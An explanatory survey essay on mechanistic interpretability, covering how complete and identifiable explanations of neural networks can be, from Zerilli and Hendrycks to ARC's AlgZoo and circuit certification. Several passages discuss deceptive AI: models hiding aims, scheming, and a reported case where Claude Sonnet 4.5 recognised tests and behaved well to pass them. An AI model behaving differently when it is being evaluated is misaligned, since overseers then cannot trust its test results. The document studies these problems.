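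Building a new detector tests the description in a way that switching off parts of the old one doesn't. A researcher who keeps a circuit and removes everything else can rely on trained weights that nobody understands, but someone setting weights by hand has to know what each group of them is for. Kästner and Crook admit that this kind of research takes a lot of time and money, and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. Like Williams and colleagues, they think that how much explanation is enough depends on people's purposes. They add that some purposes require an account of the whole system, which no collection of separate answers is likely to provide.

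### Reasons without a mechanism

A person who has been refused a loan or parole wants to know whether the decision was justified. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that a brief explanation in terms of reasons is often enough to judge this, without a fuller account of the underlying mechanism, as long as the explanation lets people predict the system's other decisions significantly better than chance.

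Part of Zerilli's argument is that people accept such explanations from one another. If a council bans tall buildings, it can explain that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities. Brain scans of all the councillors would provide more detail, but they wouldn't help a resident decide whether the ban was reasonable. Brains, like neural networks, are hard to follow, and Zerilli thinks machines that take over human decisions should meet the same standard as people unless there is some special reason to treat them differently.

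Zerilli uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires to see whether this makes its behaviour easier to predict. He does not claim that the networks literally have beliefs. In one case, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow isn't a property of wolves, so the explanation "it believed that snow indicates a wolf" is enough to reject the classification as unjustified, and a detailed account of the layers wouldn't change that verdict.

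On this view, an explanation can be useful even if it names the wrong cause. Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending uses age and criminal history, which correlate with race in its data, but doesn't use race itself. Zerilli says that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It might help someone notice that the tool treats racial groups differently. But it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know how to change the scores, since altering only the recorded race would leave every score the same.

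Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need deeper explanations, for example to repair a malfunction. In other cases a system's reason may be clear but too strange to evaluate. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. This was probably because doctors treated them more aggressively, so concluding that they needed less care would have been a dangerous mistake. Even a complete account of the network wouldn't have prevented that mistake, because it wouldn't have included how the hospital treated these patients.

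His argument also assumes that the systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. He was writing about systems trained on labelled examples to make particular kinds of decision, and the assumption is much less safe for current language models. Williams and colleagues' list of open problems in the field includes how to detect deception from a model's internals and whether models have the states required to deceive at all. If a model could hide its aims, reasons that fitted its past behaviour might fail to predict what it does when the stakes change. Even an honest model's account of itself can be wrong. For example, a model may add numbers by rotation but output an explanation that involves carrying the one.

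### Whether researchers can choose easy questions

If completeness depends on the question, researchers can make an explanation complete by choosing a question that it already answers. In Jørgensen's puzzle, for example, an algorithm identifies the wrong cause but makes no false predictions as long as people ask only about inputs that are equal. Nature doesn't determine the right question either. Franklin-Hall points out that no behaviour is "delivered to us by the world", because people have to choose which behaviour to explain.

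Researchers who choose the question still can't choose its answer. Wang and colleagues picked a narrow task with only two names to choose between, which suited their methods. After fixing the task and the tests, they still found that their circuit was incomplete. Jørgensen's algorithm fails when the question is which input caused the output.

The answer to an easy question is most misleading when it is presented as the answer to a harder one. The tests support well the modest claim that this circuit helps GPT-2 small choose between two names in sentences like these, but they provide little evidence that it explains how the model keeps track of people. Slightly changing the question after the explanation is finished can reveal the difference between such claims. For example, Wang and colleagues expected from the circuit that the model would make more mistakes when a prompt repeated both names,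 but the circuit didn't fully explain those mistakes.

The questions can also come from people affected by the system or responsible for regulating it. Someone refused parole wants to know why, and a complete explanation of how the network recognises dates would not help them. A regulator may want to know whether the system will fail on untested inputs. The developers could answer the prisoner's question completely and still be unable to answer the regulator's.

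## The view that a complete and understandable explanation cannot be had

Some critics doubt that a large model will ever have an explanation that is both complete and understandable. A model's arithmetic covers every input, but no person can take it in, and the explanations that people can understand have gaps. A regulator who asks whether a system will fail on untested inputs may therefore want an answer that nobody can supply.

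### Fitting a terabyte into a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that anyone is unlikely to distil an advanced model's behaviour into an explanation people can grasp. The model's weights take up terabytes. People can keep only a little in mind at once, so the explanation would have to be short, perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If someone could distil the behaviour that far, they add, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, it would have been "a solved problem ages ago".

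A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2 to the power of 8,000 possible kilobyte paragraphs. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so there are 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible terabyte files. If every file had a paragraph describing it, an average of 2 to the power of 7,999,999,992,000 files would have to share each paragraph. A reader could not tell from the paragraph which file it described, however well it was written.

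However, the count applies to files in general, and some files, such as a terabyte of zeros, have very short descriptions. Training doesn't produce random files, and the network that adds by rotating uses a method that takes only four steps to describe. Many different files also behave identically, so an explanation of the behaviour doesn't need to distinguish between them.

The claim that a short explanation would make a much smaller model possible assumes that the explanation must be able to replace the model. One sentence can explain how to find a number in a phone book with hundreds of pages, but the reader still needs the book to look up a particular person. Similarly, researchers might explain how a model recalls an athlete's sport without listing every athlete.

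Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity is there to handle exceptions, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that a summary loses these cases first. If a rule correctly describes what a model does on 99.9% of prompts, and the model receives ten million prompts a day, the rule is wrong for 10,000 of them. The dangerous behaviour may be among those.

They also question whether a model's answer always comes from a process that a person could understand. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over another, because many slight influences combined to produce the choice. A model's answer might arise the same way, in which case a full list of its causes would contain nothing worth singling out.

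### What a coarse account can predict

An explanation can support sound predictions even if it is too coarse to predict exactly what a system will do. Nobody can predict every move of a chess engine that plays far better than they do, since anyone who could would play as well as the engine. But if they learn that it searches many moves ahead and gives high scores to positions in which it is winning, they can confidently predict that it will beat an ordinary player. Researchers might discover that a signal inside a language model tracks whether a conversation is a test, and that artificially changing this signal changes how the model behaves. They still couldn't predict the model's next paragraph, but they would know not to rely on its test results.

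This reply works well for questions with coarse answers, but it is less reassuring about rare failures. Chess has fixed rules, so a description of how the engine chooses moves applies to any game it will play. A language model will be used in situations that nobody has tested, and one exception may be enough to make the claim "it won't help anyone build a weapon" false. To show that the exceptions don't matter, researchers may need the details that the coarse account left out.

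Hendrycks and Hiscott favour coarser accounts. They think researchers should start from high-level properties of a network, much as meteorologists study weather without following individual molecules. They recommend representation engineering, which looks inside a network for patterns of activity across many neurons, rather than for individual neurons or circuits, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. They report that this approach, which they have worked on, has made models more honest and harder to attack.

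They also point to a decade of disappointing results. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more favourable, noting that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. That is evidence that partial explanations can be useful. Neither the failures nor this success settles whether a complete explanation is possible, since a bad method can miss an explanation that exists.

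### One behaviour, many pathways

Another objection, from multiple realizability, would apply even if a model were small enough to study part by part. Philosophers usually raise it against reductionism, but it is also a problem for explaining a behaviour by listing the parts that produce it. If different parts can produce the same behaviour, a correct list may become wrong after a small change to the network or the task.

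This can happen within a single network, as when backup heads take over from missing name movers in GPT-2 small. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe another case, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. These components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, which suggests that other parts of the model were also involved.

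Networks also differ from one another. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks on modular addition, and each used a different set of frequencies, so a list for one would have been wrong about the others. A developer who trains a new version of a model may have to make a new list.

The best reply is that a description of the method one network uses can apply to other networks even when a list of its parts doesn't. For example, all five of those networks used rotations to add. An explanation can also cover backups by specifying which attention heads will copy the name if the usual ones fail.

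But researchers can give this reply only after they have found the shared method, and equally accurate networks can have different circuits. The number of conditions about backups also grows quickly, because a complete list would have to cover what happens after removing every possible combination of heads. A complete list of parts therefore looks impractical for a large model, although a coarser explanation could still be correct.

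### Whether a model has beliefs

A description of a model's internal parts may not answer some questions posed in psychological terms. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal findings are too fragile to establish whether a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions. They criticise the common procedure of listing the features of a belief and then looking for an internal state that has them. On one such list, a model's beliefs should be mostly true, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide what the model does.

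To find such states, researchers train probes on a model's activations for true and false sentences. The results have changed several times. A probe that worked on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Later studies found a single direction that separated true from false sentences in larger models, then replaced it with two, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe might also detect something that usually goes along with truth, such as what experts widely believe.

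Friedman and Duede are most concerned that these methods can't distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to act on it whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is honest for the purposes of a trial, but refuse to lend the client money afterwards. Accepted claims can be mostly true and consistent, cover many subjects and guide action, so they can meet every condition on the list. But a belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. People can therefore tell the two apart by changing the evidence and the stakes, which a probe trained on a set of labelled sentences doesn't do.

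The same internal finding can also support opposite conclusions about intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may choose the last word in advance, such as "hat", while the alternative "cat" continues to influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede answer that people often carry out a plan while keeping a second option open.

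They think researchers should start from behaviour, citing an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with electric fields, and biologists had studied their responses by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, the biologists realised that such broad signals were mainly communication, while prey produced narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

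For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. In one study they describe, researchers asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had read about or debated the topic, both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly. The researchers found this without examining the models' internals.

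One reply is that behaviour can mislead too. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. This was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with recognising a test from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

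The researchers still had to observe behaviour to get the figure of 8%, so this case doesn't favour internal evidence alone. The Google DeepMind team also warns that it is hard to be sure such a change isn't a side effect of the intervention. Friedman and Duede allow for combining methods, since they expect important results from research on internal mechanisms and deny only that it provides the largest part of the explanation. They make a convincing case against relying on a probe trained on one set of sentences. But a researcher could record the same internal state while changing the evidence and the stakes, which would test for belief better than either method alone.

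### Counting success by useful results

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete explanations. Neel Nanda, the first author of the study of modular addition, now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Introducing a 2025 interview with him, Robert Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". Late that year, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to work it could test on current models.

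Google DeepMind's team measures success by proxy tasks, which are tasks researchers can attempt now and where doing well would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently under test. In one, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. In another, researchers look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. These tasks can require a good deal of understanding, but not a complete explanation. Anthropic's researchers knew very little about what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, and their best method used a pattern they got from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

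The team gives several reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach:

- Networks store features in overlapping patterns, sometimes spread across layers.
- What a model does increasingly depends on randomly sampled text, long conversations and the use of tools, which makes the whole process much more complicated.
- Methods that divide activations into features leave substantial errors, which show no sign of disappearing.
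- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.

The team can't rule out that more time and investment would overcome these problems, but their own experience made them wary. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features. They judged the autoencoders largely by how accurately they reproduced the activations, and later found it hard to say what a smaller error meant. Testing the autoencoders on tasks was more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false.

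Proxy tasks can mislead as well. In the team's example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a test but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the case for the pragmatic approach "quietly broken". One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that scientists can rarely predict what a major discovery will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their research this way. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest improvements.

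### Counting success by stricter tests

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares this to using a debugger, which shows programmers what their software is doing at each step so that they don't have to guess from a few printed values. He thinks such understanding is most valuable when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may be scheming, or secretly working against its developers. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

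Gao proposes testing an explanation of a feature by using it to predict when the feature will be active, replacing the real activations with the predicted ones, and checking that the model still performs as well. He proposes testing a circuit with causal scrubbing, or something stricter, and again checking for any loss of performance. Gao admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. For him, success therefore means passing increasingly strict tests.

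He sees progress in OpenAI's sparse models. The name-choosing circuit has 1,664 channels (26 attention heads with 64 each), while a circuit in a sparse model can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The test of the sparse circuits was also slightly stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole range of training text, not just over similar sentences. But randomly chosen parts of the sparse models generally make much less sense than those in the chosen circuits. Gao expects that researchers can extend the method to existing models, but calls this a guess.

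A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what "full understanding" could mean. If one person must be able to answer any question about a model, the goal is unattainable, because nobody could hold that much detail in their head. If the person may look up the relevant details for each question, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which again requires all the detail. If fairly reliable answers are enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious instead of pragmatic.

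This version of the argument from size is better because it doesn't depend on how long an explanation may be. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the possible benefits justify the attempt. Even if both sides settled for fairly reliable answers, they would still judge research differently. Gao would count a more faithful circuit as progress before anyone had found a use for it, whereas the Google DeepMind team thinks researchers should also show that ambitious work helps with tasks.

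### A network with 432 parameters

After this debate, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, to provide test cases for full understanding. ARC's standard for full understanding treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy, deduced from the network's structure instead of measured on sample inputs.

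ARC then measures the total surprise in bits. Each yes-or-no check of the weights adds one bit if it could have gone either way. Any part of the network's accuracy that the estimate leaves unexplained adds more. ARC calls an understanding full if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Roughly, the explanation shouldn't rely on more coincidences than training had to bring about.

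The easiest example has 10 parameters. The network reads two numbers and says which is the second-largest, in other words the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 times. It gives each position a score, and the position with the higher score is its answer. The difference between the two scores is the first number times one coefficient, minus the second number times another. The coefficients depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls into. ARC's explanation takes these checks:

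| What ARC checked | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of the two coefficients is larger, in four of the regions | 4 |
| That the two coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The two near-equalities add the most bits because each is a match to within 1 part in 2,048, which is about as unlikely as 11 coin tosses all landing heads. Together the checks predict an error rate very close to the measured one, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

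The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC tried hard to understand another with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but did not succeed. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number before the latest one. This gave them an idea for a network they built by hand, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in their own. They had found a good way to do the task without showing that the trained network does it that way. Checking each region separately wouldn't help, because the number of regions grows so fast in deeper networks that the checks would require more bits than the weights contain.

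A list of 432 numbers fits on a page or two, so a model's size can't be the only obstacle. ARC's standard is demanding, though, and someone who wanted only a rough idea of the network's method might be satisfied with much less. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate this network's accuracy as well as one could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. It hopes to find an algorithm that produces such estimates for much larger networks, and describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". If the algorithm worked, it might produce explanations that are complete by ARC's standard but that no person could follow.

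## Whether experiments can single out one explanation

ARC's researchers built a network that found the second-largest number more accurately than the trained one, but they couldn't show that the two used the same method. Even an explanation that passes every test is open to a similar doubt, because a rival may pass them all too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't identify either of them, however often they check the total. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if the tests rule out every incompatible rival.

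When several explanations fit the same experiments, researchers can't be sure which causes are relevant, because each explanation may include different ones. Understanding and predicting the network also become harder, since explanations that fit every test so far can predict different results on the next. A perfect score for an algorithm or a circuit is therefore weaker evidence for it if many others would have scored the same. Competing explanations don't matter to someone who only wants to recompute the output, since any explanation that gives the right outputs will do. They also don't affect a full list of weights and activations, which researchers can read directly from the network.

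Sometimes a further experiment rules out the rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an OR gate like the earlier one, in which A alone, B alone and both parts together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the only correct answer, both parts together, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

Suppose the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only A, so only the circuit with both parts is left. Extra tests like these can rule out explanations that fitted perfectly before, but can never increase the number that fit. In this case, though, the researcher already knew which two parts to force.

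### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted competing explanations of networks small enough to check every candidate of certain kinds. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or. An explanation had to specify which logical steps the network takes and where in the network they occur. Two explanations were incompatible if they had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way, but differed in the steps or their locations.

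The researchers first ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, which can often be done in more than one way. In the small exclusive-or network described at the beginning, the first hidden unit has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if anything above 0 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The AND label doesn't work there, because the other hidden unit is also an AND gate, and two AND gates can't distinguish one input being on from neither being on. But in the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, an average of 536 sets of labels worked for each circuit, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

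Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. Exclusive or can be written as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers listed 56 such formulas and used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms on this network. Both algorithms scored 100%, and between them they matched the network in 159 different ways.

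Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of competing explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of competing explanations, at least up to four functions. That gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same parts. However, the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 working circuits.

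Many of the 45,543 explanations may differ only in a connection or a label, so they shouldn't be counted as 45,543 different theories of the network. A function with four possible inputs also gives few opportunities to refute any of them. The circuits only had to work on ordinary inputs, which was too weak a test in the OR example. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed the interventions that researchers use to test algorithms in much larger models.

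### Whether to insist on a single explanation

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether every behaviour must have a unique explanation. One option is to accept several, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe different underlying entities but predict the same results.

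This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the two formulations predict the same result for every experiment, while two circuits may do so only for the experiments someone has tried. If A-only and B-only are both acceptable explanations of the OR gate, an engineer who relies on the first will wrongly expect switching off A to stop the output. Accepting several explanations is safer when researchers also specify which interventions the explanations predict the same results for.

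The other option is to demand uniqueness and make the tests stricter. In the experiments, choosing the explanation with the fewest parts still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give causal evidence that anything it leaves out doesn't matter. They also suggest judging explanations by several criteria together. But they accept that uniqueness may be unattainable.

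### When different circuits are rivals

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but there is reason to expect that many would reproduce its behaviour on a given task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that one task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. A circuit's output depends on a sum of contributions from its connections. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of the model that some very different sets of connections must produce nearly the same sum. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, the small difference between the sums won't change the prediction. The proof doesn't show that all of these circuits would pass stricter tests.

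This can affect a real demonstration. The company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how many neurons in such a group are needed to change the answer. The experiments used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as one that leads from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, setting the neurons in each subset to the values they have when the model answers only the first step.

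Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Usually fewer were enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subsets had four, seven and eight neurons in the three models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This happened more often when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. The search covered only the 12 chosen neurons, so there may be more rival explanations involving other neurons.

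However, circuits with different parts don't always use different methods. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy part of a sequence. For example, after "A B C D" and a later "A B C", the model should predict "D". They extracted separate circuits for rare and common tokens, and these had noticeably different connections. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of token generally also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

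Makou and colleagues conclude that the search had picked different members of a large family of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the tests showed that the two rules used different circuits. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it compared were not interchangeable, so researchers need to test each new set of circuits for interchangeability.

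Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share a method without first identifying it. They make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, then compare the internal activations. If the networks share a method, a network should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network. A score of 1 means its own variants are closer only half the time, as expected by chance, and a score of 0 means they are always closer.

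They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of the networks sorted the list and others looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks that used the same detailed method scored high, pairs that sorted in different ways scored 0.43 on average, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. On a task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", the average scores within two families of language models were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between the families. Earlier research had found that the families use different circuits. If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But to make the variants, they must know which parts are outside the circuit, and that may be what is in doubt.

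### Explanations of random networks

Another way to expose a weak test is to try it where there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

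*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks with random weights. Probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have all found plausible structure in such networks, and so have searches for algorithms with very flexible alignment maps. The paper recommends running the same analysis on many random networks and asking how often they do as well as the trained one. The *p*-value is

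(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper tries this on BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the numbers that stand for each word, and random layers can preserve it. A probe that beats chance can read the information. If it also beats the random copies, that is evidence that training contributed to the information.

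The right comparison depends on the claim being tested. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. This showed that the chosen neurons mattered to the answer. But giving them the values they had on other questions about capitals also made almost no difference, because their values were nearly the same for every question. Yavuz therefore found no evidence that they carried anything specific to the question.

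Beating random networks doesn't make an explanation unique either. In the OR example, the explanation that mentions only A could beat every random network and still leave out B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The quantity to minimise is then

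*L*(*e*) = the average, over the questions *q*, of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives to *q*),

where *e* is an explanation and *D* measures the error. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest *L*, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. If several candidates tie, researchers should report all of them, and they should also report how much the result varies with the data and the settings.

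Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but others can see that choice. Choosing fewer questions can't make an explanation unique, because dropping a question rules out no rival explanations and may allow more of them.

### What observing and intervening can establish

Researchers can also go wrong by drawing a stronger conclusion than their kind of experiment allows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of evidence, which they illustrate with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

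| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations differ between refusals and other answers | Someone can predict refusal from these activations | Whether the model uses them to refuse |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, or the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model |
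| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues think that researchers often have the first or second kind of evidence but make claims that need the third. For example, researchers may find that switching off a circuit changes a model's behaviour on the tested prompts, and then call the circuit the key cause of that behaviour. Joshi and colleagues think that most counterfactual claims cannot be verified without carefully controlled data.

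That seems too pessimistic for a neural network, because researchers can rerun exactly the same prompt with one value changed, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug. The pessimism is more convincing when the change is described in higher-level terms. To find out what the model would have done "if it had recognised the request as harmful", researchers must know which activations count as recognising harm, and several alignment maps may fit.

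What researchers can identify depends on what they can change. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking or weighing, but a magnet separates them at once. Similarly, if every harmful request in an experiment is also rude, no amount of data from that experiment will show whether an internal signal tracks harm or rudeness. To find out, the researchers need polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones.

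### The cost of certifying a claim

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint, work out when a finite experiment can establish a claim about a network's mechanism and how many trials it needs. They call a claim certified when a procedure asserts it that would have had at most a chosen probability, usually 5%, of asserting it if it were false. The cost depends on the information distance, *D*\*. This measures how much an average trial helps to distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. In symbols,

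*D*\* = max over *w* of min over θ′ of Σ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ under θ, *P*ₐ under θ′).

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and *P*ₐ gives the probabilities of the results of a trial of type *a*. KL is a standard measure of how much evidence a result gives, on average, for θ over θ′. The experimenter chooses *w*, the proportion of trials of each type, so that the θ′ hardest to tell apart from θ is as easy as possible to rule out.

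If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. He and colleagues construct two small networks, one with loops and one without. For any given input, both networks produce each output with the same probability at the moment the experimenter reads it, so experiments on inputs and outputs at that moment can never reveal which network has the loops. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average.

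If *D*\* is above zero, certifying the claim takes at least ln(1/α)/*D*\* trials on average, where α is the permitted probability of error. Suppose the claim is that changing certain units switches a network's answer more than 90% of the time, and the real rate is 94%. The closest way for the claim to be false is a rate of exactly 90%, so

*D*\* = 0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102.

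With α at 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3.00, and the minimum is about 293 trials. If the real rate were 92%, the minimum would be about 1,260. Halving the distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

### Same accuracy, different circuits

He and his colleagues applied this to 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward in their hidden units. Each network had six hidden units and had learned to determine with 100% accuracy whether the number of 1s so far was odd. They replaced the values of some units with those from a different sequence and checked whether the network continued as if it had read the other sequence. The smallest set of units that achieved this more than 90% of the time, which they called the smallest circuit, had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

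Similar tests measured how many attention heads a model needs to choose between two names. GPT-2 small needed three, while five models with the same design, each trained from a different random start, needed two. In each of those five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the test, so experiments can sometimes single out one smallest set. The size of a circuit depends on the threshold for passing, though. The best three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded 90.5% of the time, so a threshold of 95% would require a fourth.

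He and colleagues then tested seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on choosing names, recalling capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they recorded a claim that a certain number of heads or fewer would be enough, and the range of trials they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials, and the number of trials was within the predicted range in 89% of cases. The other three claims are undecided, since failing to certify a claim doesn't show that it is false.

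The certificates improve on the usual practice, in which researchers measure a circuit's success on a batch of prompts and report whether it passed. Under that practice, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time even with 2,000.

### Why a certified circuit can be incomplete

One successful example is enough to show that some set of at most three heads is sufficient. Other sets may work just as well, and the successful one may fail on up to a tenth of the prompts. The heads are also sufficient only in a narrow sense, because their values come from a full run on another prompt. Earlier layers have already computed those values, and later layers still have to turn them into an answer. Three heads can therefore be sufficient in GPT-2 small even though the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the same task has 26 heads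 and depends on MLPs that nobody has explained.

Showing that no smaller set is enough takes much more computation, because it means ruling out every smaller set. For the language models, He and colleagues needed about 1,000 trials to rule out all the single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all the pairs. They could determine the exact size of the smallest circuit in only six of the 16 combinations of model and task, and knowing the size still doesn't explain what the heads do.

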